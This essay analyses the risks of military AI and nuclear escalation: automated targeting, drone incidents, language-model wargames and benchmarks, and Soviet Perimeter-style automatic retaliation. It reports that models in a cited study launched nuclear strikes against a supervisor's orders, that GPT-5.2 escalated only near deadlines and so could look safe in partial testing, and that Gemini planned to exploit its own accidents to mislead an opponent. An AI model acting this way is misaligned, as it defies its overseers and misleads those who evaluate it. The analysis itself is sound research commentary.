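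A conventional fight could become nuclear if automated strikes hit equipment that also serves nuclear forces. Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that countries increasingly use the same command systems for conventional and nuclear missions. An attack on such a system, even by mistake during a limited conventional strike, could make a government feel it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

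The coastal radar in the earlier example of inadvertent escalation both guides anti-ship missiles and warns of nuclear attack. In a naval war, targeting software ranks it as a high-priority target because it threatens the fleet. An autonomous drone that homes in on radar signals finds it even more easily, because the radar's signal matches the drone's target profile. Nothing in the signal indicates that nuclear commanders also depend on the radar.

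After the strike, those commanders can no longer see missiles approaching from that direction. If they take sensible precautions, such as moving missile trucks out of their bases, the enemy may think they are preparing to launch.

The loss of the radar also makes the next false alarm more dangerous. In the earlier example of a crisis alarm, silence from an independent sensor cut the estimated chance of a real attack from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. Once the radar is destroyed, its silence is no longer evidence against an attack, so the estimate stays at 50 per cent. It may rise further if leaders believe that an enemy planning a nuclear strike would destroy the radar first.

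People could make the same targeting mistake with a paper list. Automation adds to the danger when it produces targets faster than experts on the enemy's nuclear forces can check them. Automation could also help prevent the mistake if someone had entered the shared sites in a database that blocked strikes on them. But governments often keep the purpose of such sites secret, so an attacker may not know which ones to enter.

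At least one partial test came in May 2024, when a Ukrainian drone damaged a radar at Armavir that was part of Russia's nuclear early-warning network. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It had other radars, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so the strike could not have been preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear attack. The same damage would be more alarming in a war between Russia and the United States, or to a country with only one or two such radars.

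### Drone incidents have often stayed limited

Sceptics can point to several incidents in which a government lost a drone and did not escalate. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016 and returned it within days. In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and brought it down, and the two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

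The most serious case was in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump had strikes on Iran ready but called them off. He said they might have killed 150 people, which would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a crewed American plane nearby but chose not to. If he was telling the truth, whether an aircraft had a crew influenced both sides' decisions to hold back.

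Experimental evidence supports this. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg compared wargames in which national security professionals responded to the loss of either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Players who lost a drone retaliated less severely. The study is stronger evidence on this point than RAND's single game because Lin-Greenberg varied whether the aircraft had a crew.

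Restraint is less likely once a drone kills someone. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Many earlier attacks in the region had drawn much smaller replies, but this time the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Militia attacks on American forces then largely stopped, so a constant multiplier describes some real exchanges poorly.

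In all these cases, people decided how to respond and had hours or days to do it. The incidents are good evidence that leaders can tolerate losing a machine, but we can't infer from them what would happen if software chose the response, because it would hold back as Trump did only if somebody had programmed it to.

Drones may also make incidents more frequent, because governments will send them where they would not risk a pilot and opponents will be more willing to shoot at them. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two clashes a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of growing into a serious conflict. The chance of at least one such conflict is just under 10 per cent a year. If drones cut the chance of escalation to 1 per cent per clash but raise the number of clashes to 20 a year, the yearly chance of a serious conflict rises to about 18 per cent.

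## Do language models advise escalation?

In simulated crises, language models often recommend threats, including nuclear ones, but they seldom recommend a nuclear attack when they answer a single question. They go further in long games against each other. The results depend heavily on the model, the rules and the wording, and a model may answer the same question differently if asked again. Most of these tests make the model play a national leader, whereas an officer would be more likely to ask it for options or a summary.

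A language model's advice could matter even if people make every decision. In RAND's wargame, people chose how to respond after machines had clashed, and in a real crisis some might consult a language model first. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) pitted three such models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne, a strategy scholar, told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but he said that models already advise human strategists and that he expects them to do so more.

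### The first wargames

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country picked from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a language model then described the consequences. Some simulations began in peace, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

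According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), all five models escalated early on, in no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. An officer would be unlikely to use a model without this training.

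In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted when the scenario changed. These models are old too, but the more recent nuclear tests lack a human comparison.

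The next generation of models did not clearly do better. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 of them, including GPT-4o and o1. In simulations, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and models with stronger reasoning were not safer.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games involved two invented superpowers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

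On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose what it would actually do. The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, even if it only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that choice with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident was told that it was one.

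The table shows how far each model escalated. When a model played against itself, both sides are counted, so each model has 14 appearances. Tactical nuclear weapons are for military targets on or near the battlefield, while strategic attacks can destroy cities.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
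| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of the 21 games. That count may include games in which no nuclear weapon exploded, because two of the actions above that level are threats to attack cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

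The models made about 650 choices in all, and most were much milder. Payne counts 28 choices at or above the tactical level that the opponent still had a turn to answer. Even if every player had also gone that far on its last turn, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of all choices. Nuclear signals and threats were much more common. At least 268 choices, or 41 per cent, involved nuclear weapons in some way.

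Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear moves. For the 28 most extreme moves, Payne gives 14 per cent in one place and 18 per cent in another, which would be four or five cases.

### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two games out of six, compared with six out of six open-ended games.

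The change in GPT-5.2 is probably not due to chance. If the deadline made no difference, there would be about a three in 1,000 chance that only one of its nine appearances at that level would be in an open-ended game.

It is much less certain that the deadline caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. The open-ended scenarios were about keeping allies' confidence and a rising power challenging a declining one. The scenarios with deadlines were a race for minerals, a military standoff, a plot to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear first strike. In the first-strike scenario, the prompt stated that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model could use nuclear weapons there simply by following its instructions. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines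 from that of the rest of each scenario.

The race for minerals is a better test, because its prompt does not mention nuclear weapons or a threat to the country's survival. The side that held more territory at the end of turn 15 would win all the mining rights. In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the software did not enforce the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back. Both cases suggest that the deadline affected GPT-5.2's choices.

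Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, whereas a president responding to a missile warning has only minutes to decide. The models went through the same stages of reasoning on the last turn as on the first, but because the game was about to end, a player could use a nuclear weapon on the last turn without facing retaliation on a later one. Real leaders would have to live with the consequences of a strike, however urgent the deadline.

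The result is therefore better evidence of how a model behaves when it is about to lose a game than of how it would advise a hurried commander. It is still a warning to anyone testing a model's safety, because GPT-5.2 would have looked cautious to someone who saw only the open-ended games.

### Accidents and concessions

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but in two games the accident rule escalated its choice to that level. In one, it had chosen a final warning before a strategic strike. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes combined with a strategic threat. Both choices were already extreme, though GPT-5.2 had described the tactical strikes as limited to military targets in the disputed territory. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on turn four of a first-strike game.

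An alarming prompt does not always produce an immediate nuclear response. In one game of the first-strike scenario, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Its stated reason was that the intelligence about an imminent attack had significant gaps. Claude went on to win.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, roughly as expected. If each nuclear-level choice has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, a game with 20 such choices has an 88 per cent chance of at least one.

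Some models planned to exploit their own accidents. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably thought it was more willing to take risks than it was, and that it would use this impression to hold on to territory. A real government might be tempted to do the same after one of its drones malfunctioned.

No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which the models picked 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may have made models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

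The game's rules could explain much of this more simply. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force. Territory decided the winner, and deaths did not count towards the score. A threat to destroy cities also gained little territory unless somebody had already used a nuclear weapon, so a player that wanted its threats to count had a reason to use one. A player in such a game will usually fall behind if it concedes and may win if it escalates.

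For the same reason, GPT-5.2's defeats in the open-ended games are poor evidence that restraint fails in real crises. But the rules don't fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it might use nuclear weapons. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on turn four and was over by turn seven.

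### One question, five answers

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, took a different approach in August 2026. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

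In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

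GPT-5.2, which took part in both tests, recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2 per cent of its benchmark answers but reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. Part of the difference arises because each game gave the model several chances to escalate. Games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance on each turn would give a 20 per cent chance over the whole game. Most of the remaining gap must come from other differences, such as an opponent that fights back, a score that rewards escalation and a game that is about to end.

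The models often gave different answers to the same escalation prompt. All five of a model's answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. DeepSeek's matched in 25 per cent and Gemini's in 72 per cent. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

Some of this variation came from the design of the test, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and set every model's temperature to 1. Temperature controls how often a model picks words other than the likeliest ones, so a lower setting makes its answers more repeatable. A headquarters could choose a lower setting, but its officers would still phrase their questions differently, which could also change the answers.

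Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers to a question. An officer who asks the question five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing that advice at least once. An officer who favoured a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then show his commander only that answer. If he showed every answer instead, the commander would at least know that the model's advice varied.

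A model that gives consistent advice is not necessarily cautious. Of the eight models, Gemini gave the most consistent advice on escalation. It recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, more often than any other model, but it also recommended a nuclear attack most often. DeepSeek had one of the highest rates of nuclear advice, but 78 per cent of that advice came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

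Caution about escalation also does not carry over to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini advised against cooperation about 70 per cent of the time.

### The country and the wording

Jensen and colleagues varied which country was making the decision in the benchmark's scenarios and kept everything else identical. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when the country was North Korea, 20 per cent when it was Pakistan and 10 per cent when it was the United States.

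These differences could reflect prejudice in the training data, but they could also be good advice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a model that takes this into account is not necessarily biased. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences a bias.

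An American officer might use a model to predict what North Korea will do next. If the model leans towards nuclear threats when it answers from North Korea's perspective, it could overstate the likelihood of an attack and make the officer more likely to believe a false alarm. The benchmark does not test this directly because its questions are about what a country should do, not what it will do.

The effect of which country a model plays may also vary between tests. Elbaum and Panter summarise an earlier study by Jensen and colleagues as finding that seven models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. That study counted all kinds of escalation, while the figures above count only nuclear options, so both results could be right. Even then, they would give an officer little idea of whether a model favours escalation or restraint for his own country.

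Alarming language affected the models' recommendations less than the name of the country did. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and the next mentioning a possible strategic nuclear strike. Together these increased the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and made no significant difference to the other five models. GPT-5.2's modest increase is some evidence that frightening language alone did not cause its transformation in Payne's games, though the two tests are too different to settle the question.

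The language of the prompt can also affect what models recommend. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Every prompt in their own benchmark was in English.

### Can simple instructions reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter think an ordinary user can do a lot to restrain a model. They repeated the peaceful version of Rivera's wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B, and changed either its temperature or a few lines of its instructions. They scored each day's actions, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran each version ten times.

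| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Fifty words of expert advice on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to work through the problem helped much more than giving it advice. The instruction about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, but the unmodified model had launched only about six across ten runs with eight countries each. If most came from one or two runs, luck could explain much of the drop. Every version still became more aggressive over the 14 days, although the best ones ended about 40 per cent less aggressive than the original.

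Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are promising, but testing one small model in one scenario is weak evidence for such a broad claim. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard case because it had little safety training, but it could equally have been an easy one, since a model that escalates a lot has more room to improve.

Lowering the temperature also has a drawback. A very low temperature makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time, which removes most of the threats if the model would otherwise recommend restraint in 70 per cent of its answers. But if it would otherwise recommend a threat in 60 per cent, the same setting removes most of the restraint. Elbaum and Panter themselves note that another study found large differences between models at a temperature of zero.

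The instructions worked because the model followed its user's lead. An officer who believed that only toughness would stop the enemy could presumably write a prompt that pushed the model toward escalation. The score also did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that always advised doing nothing would score very well, even if its advice encouraged an invasion.

### From a game to a headquarters

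Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, object to how people have interpreted results like Payne's. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), they call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames. A wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, and a game without people can show only how models behave.

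This is a good reason not to use Payne's games to predict how a nuclear war between human leaders would unfold. It is a weaker objection to using them to study what a model might advise, because there an officer needs to know how the model itself behaves. The officer would still need to know whether a model that escalates as a player also escalates as an adviser.

A language model may behave differently when it advises an officer than when it plays a leader. Payne gave each leader a personality, and one was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. A model that plays this character well may escalate because the character would, whereas an officer who asks for the risks of each option is not asking the model to play anyone. The characters do not explain why the models behaved differently from one another, because each model played both leaders and the models kept their different styles.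 But the characters may still have made all three models more aggressive.

In practice, a language model would seldom have to pick its advice from a fixed list. Jensen and colleagues checked how much their list mattered by rerunning a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all four subjects, the alternatives they offered mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The fixed list therefore left out some nuance in the advice but probably did not hide many peaceful ideas.

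A bigger problem is that Payne's results and the benchmark lack a human comparison, so they cannot show whether experts would have been more cautious in the same position. Payne calls his rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders have never played for points that rewarded escalation. Panda and Reddie report an anecdotal impression that human wargames also exaggerate states' willingness to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson's AI players, however, stopped short of war, so models do not escalate to nuclear use in every game.

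Panda and Reddie's explanation for the escalation is also a reason to expect some escalation in models' advice. Models learn from published writing, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn the threats without the doubts. The same training text would influence a model whether it was playing a president or drafting a memo, though Panda and Reddie admit that their explanation is hard to prove.

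They think models are better used to help people run wargames, such as by writing scenarios, sorting the notes afterwards or suggesting how an adversary might respond. Predicting an adversary's response is close to real staff work, and a model that exaggerated the adversary's resolve could do harm there without ever recommending an attack. Jensen and colleagues also worry that decision-support tools that readily offer nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal. The influence of either kind of advice would depend partly on how closely officers checked it.

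These results may not apply to models released since the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in more of Payne's games than either rival, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never recommended a nuclear attack in the benchmark. The newer model may be more cautious, or a single question may have given it less reason to escalate than a losing game would. Finding out would require giving both models the same test. Even then, a military system built on either model might behave differently, because its instructions, documents and tools could change the model's answers.

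## Does automatic retaliation prevent war or make an accident more likely?

Automatic retaliation might prevent a war if an enemy hoped to escape a nuclear reply by killing a country's leaders, but it also adds a new way for a nuclear war to start by accident. Nobody has good figures for the benefit or the danger. For a country with submarines that an enemy cannot find, the added danger probably outweighs the benefit, because the submarines already deter most attacks. The balance is harder to judge for a country without them.

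### A reply that nobody has to order

A country's missiles can survive an attack but go unfired if the only people allowed to order a launch are dead or out of contact. Suppose an attacker thinks a strike on the enemy's capital has a 60 per cent chance of preventing any order, and rates the harm from retaliation at 100. The expected harm to him from striking first is then 40. If a machine would order retaliation in nine out of ten of the cases where the leaders could not, the expected harm rises to 94. Under the earlier formula, with *b* at 100, he should now strike first only if he is almost certain that the other side is about to attack.

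The defender's leaders also have less reason to rush. If they expect their side to retaliate no matter what happens to them, they can wait to see whether a warning is real.

Automation also addresses doubts about whether a surviving leader would want to retaliate, since revenge saves nobody once the country has been destroyed. Schelling's partial answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe it, but the first can step closer to the edge and make a fatal slip more likely. A machine that launches missiles makes retaliation more credible still, because it follows its program whether or not the launch makes sense by then.

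The extreme version of automatic retaliation is a doomsday machine. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) traces the idea to a February 1950 radio broadcast in which the physicist Leo Szilard described hydrogen bombs that could cover the world in radioactive dust. A country facing defeat could halt an invasion by threatening to set them off. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn developed the idea into a machine whose computer would detonate the bombs if an enemy crossed a stated line. Kahn granted that such a machine would frighten any enemy, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and one failure would kill too many people.

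### Perimeter

The closest real system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it. By this account, Perimeter came into service in 1985 and stays mostly dormant until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on home soil.

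If the sensors register an attack, the system checks its links to the General Staff, the top military command. If a link still works and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down. If no link works, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, perhaps a minister or a junior officer. On that person's order, special rockets take off from hardened silos and radio launch codes to any surviving missiles.

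According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), which draws on interviews with Russians who designed and ran the system, the Soviet Union tested the system's main parts on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent a message containing part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, which passed the launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo toward a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw what looked like an ordinary test.

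### Did anyone have to press a button?

Witnesses disagree about how much the bunker crew had to do. In Blair's account, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automatic. Yarynich stressed that the crew *can* launch, which leaves them free to refuse.

Two Soviet insiders contradicted each other more directly in interviews for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-funded study. In December 1992, General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said that a system then in place would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button. Light, radioactivity and a pressure wave would trigger it, and it would be switched on only in a crisis. Nine months later, Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines that it "was never realized".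 He said that Marshal Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, had rejected the design on the advice of Korobushin, whom Akhromeev trusted.

Most likely, the Soviet Union deployed the rockets, the sensors and a bunker crew, but not the fully automatic trigger. This fits Surikov's account and Yarynich's statement that the high command turned down several fully automatic designs before 1985. Korobushin may have confused the two systems, or the distinction may have been lost in the interview records, which are summaries based on notes. In David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, the phrase "ultrafast and automated" describes what happened after the leaders had given their order, though it is sometimes quoted as a description of Perimeter as a whole.

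In a New York Times report that the Roanoke Times (1993) reprinted, some American intelligence officials said the available evidence did not support Blair. Robert Gates, who had recently left the CIA, said his instinct was that the Russians wouldn't build such a system, but that past surprises were a reason not to rule it out. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has since said that Perimeter still works and has been improved, though outsiders cannot check this.

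Even if the crew had the final say, they might not have been much of a safeguard. Thompson pointed out to Yarynich that the officer would be alone underground with a checklist and evidence that an enemy had just destroyed his country. When asked what he would do, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

### A deterrent that nobody announced

George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter. The Soviet Union's own chief arms negotiator hadn't heard of it either. But an attacker can be deterred only by what he knows or suspects, so a secret system carries the full risk of an accident without deterring the enemy. In the example above, an attacker unaware of the machine would still expect a loss of 40 from striking first, and would learn too late that it was 94.

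The Soviet military kept quiet partly because it feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that another reason was that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. They would have had only 10 to 15 minutes to respond after radar detected American Pershing II missiles fired from West Germany. With Perimeter switched on, leaders who received an ambiguous warning could wait, knowing that retaliation was certain.

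Accounts from Korobushin and Surikov offer little sign that Perimeter made Soviet leaders feel safe enough to wait before launching. Korobushin said the missile forces based all their calculations on launching before American warheads landed, and boasted that an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Surikov said Soviet leaders preferred to strike first, because those who understood the systems doubted that they could survive an attack and respond effectively. Perimeter might still have calmed someone in a real crisis.

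Announcing the Soviet system would have helped only if the United States had believed the announcement. A test launch is not enough to prove that such a system is switched on, as the 1984 test showed, and stronger proof might also reveal how to sabotage it. The United States chose a simpler arrangement and told the Soviet Union about it. For three decades, it kept aircraft in the air whose crews could order a launch if the command posts on the ground were destroyed.

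### The American proposal

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that the United States may need an automated response system of its own. They fear that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, will leave a president too little time to respond. A RAND engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile could hit its target perhaps six minutes after launch. Under their proposal, the president would approve responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose one of those responses and order it.

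Perimeter reacts to nuclear explosions, whereas this system would act on its own assessment of weapons still in flight. A false alarm could therefore cause a launch. Horowitz warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) that a future Petrov might defer to the machine, "or that there is no Petrov". Perimeter's defenders say it made a hurried decision unnecessary, but the proposal would automate that decision.

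Lowther and McGiffin also consider a force better able to survive a first strike, for example with missiles on trucks and trains. They object that the country would have to accept many deaths before it replied. But an automatic reply cannot stop missiles already in the air, so it would save those people only if it deterred the attack. They concede that AI fails often and that it cannot learn nuclear war by practice, as a program can learn the board game Go. They also say that choosing among the options is not their main concern. Even so, they repeated their call five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing the growing Chinese and North Korean arsenals and Russia's nuclear threats.

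### Would the other side give in?

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether people find automated nuclear threats more convincing than ordinary ones. The final version, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), reports three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version of the scenario, people kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected such an attack.

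Each member of the public read one of these versions, while the Members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | 13 points higher |
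| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No difference (about 39% either way) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The second experiment dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. That blunt wording may have caused part of the first experiment's result.

The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down but did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. The result could also be due to chance. The nine-point difference represents only ten or eleven MPs, and a study that tests three outcomes, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, has about a 14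 per cent risk of at least one false positive.

A threat should persuade a calculating government by making defiance look worse than compliance. In the first experiment, automation made nuclear use look about 12 points more likely to the public if NATO crossed the line, but it also made a mistaken launch look 13 points more likely if NATO did not. Automation therefore made complying more frightening by about as much as defying. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident could push people to back down, but backing down for that reason makes sense only if it gets the machine switched off.

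These experiments tested threats made by an invader, so they are weak evidence on whether a system like Perimeter would deter a surprise attack. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, which a real government would struggle to establish. If the effect is real, it gives aggressors a reason to automate so that they can protect an invasion from interference, which would not prevent war.

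### When is the machine worth the risk?

If all nuclear wars count as equally bad, the net benefit each year is

fall in the chance of deliberate attack + fall in the chance that leaders launch on a false alarm − chance that the machine launches by mistake

An automatic retaliation system with a 0.1 per cent chance of an accidental launch each year has about a 3 per cent chance of at least one over 30 years (1 − 0.999^30). If its only benefit is deterrence, whether it is worth having depends on how likely an attack would be without it.

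| Yearly chance of deliberate attack without the machine | Cut needed to offset a 0.1% accident risk |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | Impossible |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% |

A country that already deters its enemies has the least to gain, however well the machine works.

Perimeter's defenders can argue that it reduces the risk of launching on a false alarm. Suppose leaders who rely on launch on warning have a 0.05 per cent chance each year of making that mistake, and Perimeter cuts the chance to 0.01 per cent by letting them wait. If the machine adds a risk of 0.02 per cent, the total is 0.03 per cent, and the country is safer even if the system deters nobody. The benefit disappears if the government keeps its plans to launch on warning, as Korobushin's account suggests the Soviet Union did. Lowther and McGiffin's system could not provide this benefit because it would not wait.

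Nobody outside Russia can estimate Perimeter's accident rate. Blair thought the risk was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, when the system would be on. RAND treats a false indication from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war involving Russia.

Requiring both a reported nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the General Staff before retaliating gives less protection against an accident than it seems to. Suppose that in a severe crisis there is a one in 1,000 chance that the sensors wrongly report an explosion and a one in 100 chance that the links to the General Staff fail. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is one in 100,000. But a heavy conventional bombardment of Moscow might cause both. If half the events that cause a false report also cut the links, the chance of both rises to one in 2,000.

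Automatic retaliation could also be a mistake even when the sensors are right. A single missile fired by accident might destroy the command post, and none of the reported triggers identifies who fired it.

### Submarines, and states without them

Submarines that an enemy cannot find already discourage a first strike and let leaders wait before responding. If those leaders die, somebody still has to give the order, but it doesn't have to be a machine. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters with instructions for submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the government. American commanders had authority to retaliate in similar circumstances from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, according to Bruce Blair. Officers can also make terrible mistakes, but a submarine's commander can spend days establishing what has happened.

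States without such submarines can reply that this does not help them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. For these states, the reduction in the risk of attack can outweigh the added risk of an accident. If a country faces a 2 per cent annual chance of attack and automated launch cuts that by a quarter, the chance falls by 0.5 percentage points, which is five times the accident risk in the table.

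North Korea has moved partway toward automatic retaliation. A law it adopted in 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. North Korea published the law, avoiding the Soviet Union's mistake of keeping its retaliation system secret. But the law does not mention a machine, and it could describe standing orders to officers.

Copying Perimeter would not solve North Korea's problem, because Perimeter's sensors respond to nuclear explosions and would not detect a conventional missile strike that killed the country's leaders. To cover that case, the system would have to launch whenever it lost contact with the leadership, but a power cut or a cyberattack could also break contact. The accident risk might then be far above 0.1 per cent. Automation also does not protect the weapons. Yesin admitted that Perimeter could launch only the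 missiles that survived the first strike.

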